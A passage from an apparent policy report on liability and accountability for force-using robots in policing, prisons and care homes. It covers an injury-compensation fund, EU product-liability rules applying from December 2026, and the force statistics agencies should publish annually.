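One proposal for victims whom the courts fail is a fund modelled on the American scheme for vaccine injuries. Vendors and police would pay into it at a rate set for each product, with higher rates for robots that have led to more successful claims. Victims would claim against the fund, so qualified immunity would not arise. The fund is an attractive way to compensate injuries, but a department could come to treat the payments as the price of using force, so an independent review of each incident would still be necessary.

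### European product liability from December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if nobody proves they were careless, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Robots that reached the market earlier remain under the 1985 rules.

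Suppose a care robot sold in 2027 keeps turning a resident after she pushes it away, and breaks her wrist. She must show that the robot was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. Residents with dementia foreseeably push robots away, so a manufacturer could hardly call her resistance misuse.

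If a claimant's case is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and must presume the robot was defective if the manufacturer does not comply. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep good logs. The rule helps the claimant less if only the care home holds the record, so the purchase contract should require both the manufacturer and the care home to preserve it.

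A court also presumes a product is defective when the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. The EU's machinery regulation exempts machines built specially for police, so a person injured by one could not rely on a breach of that regulation to establish the presumption.

Manufacturers remain liable for software updates they control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. A company that substantially modifies a robot outside the original manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer. A care-home chain that retrained the software a robot uses to detect refusals might therefore take on the manufacturer's liability.

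The product directive does not help someone if the robot works properly but an officer wrongly uses it to spray them. Claims against the officer, the employer or the care home depend on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier but withdrew it, and EU lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The product directive also needs national legislation, and Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

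### Figures to publish

Individual reviews can miss a pattern, such as officers who always warn some prisoners and rarely warn others. An agency should publish at least these figures every year:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Force per 1,000 encounters | An encounter starts when the robot or operator addresses someone or approaches because of them |
| Share of uses preceded by a warning | Only warnings that the person could hear and had time to obey |
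| Injuries per use of force | Include bystanders and staff, and injuries found the next day |
| Late releases | Uses that continued more than a second after resistance ended |
| Blocked or refused force | Presses that the monitor blocked, and requests that a supervisor refused |
| Incomplete records | Uses with any required part missing |
| All of these by group | Age, sex, ethnicity and disability, where lawful |
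| Force by human staff at the same site | Same definitions, before and after the robot arrived |

How an agency defines an encounter can change the rate of force more than the robot's behaviour does. Six uses of force in 4,000 encounters is 1.5 per 1,000. If the agency also counted 36,000 people who walked past the robot, the rate would fall to 0.15 per 1,000.

A rate based on only a few uses of force should be reported with a range. Six uses in 4,000 encounters are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.3 per 1,000, so a fall to four uses the next year would not show improvement. Suppose four of the six uses involved a group that accounted for 1,000 of the encounters. That group's rate would be six times everyone else's. If the true rates were equal, the group would account for four or more of the six uses about 4% of the time. A reviewer should look closely at those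 four cases straight away rather than wait years for firmer statistics.

The comparison with human staff is easy to leave out because another department often holds the staff figures. Without it, a prison could report that its robots rarely use force and not show that its guards use more than before. It could also criticise a robot for six bursts of spray that replaced thirty baton strikes.
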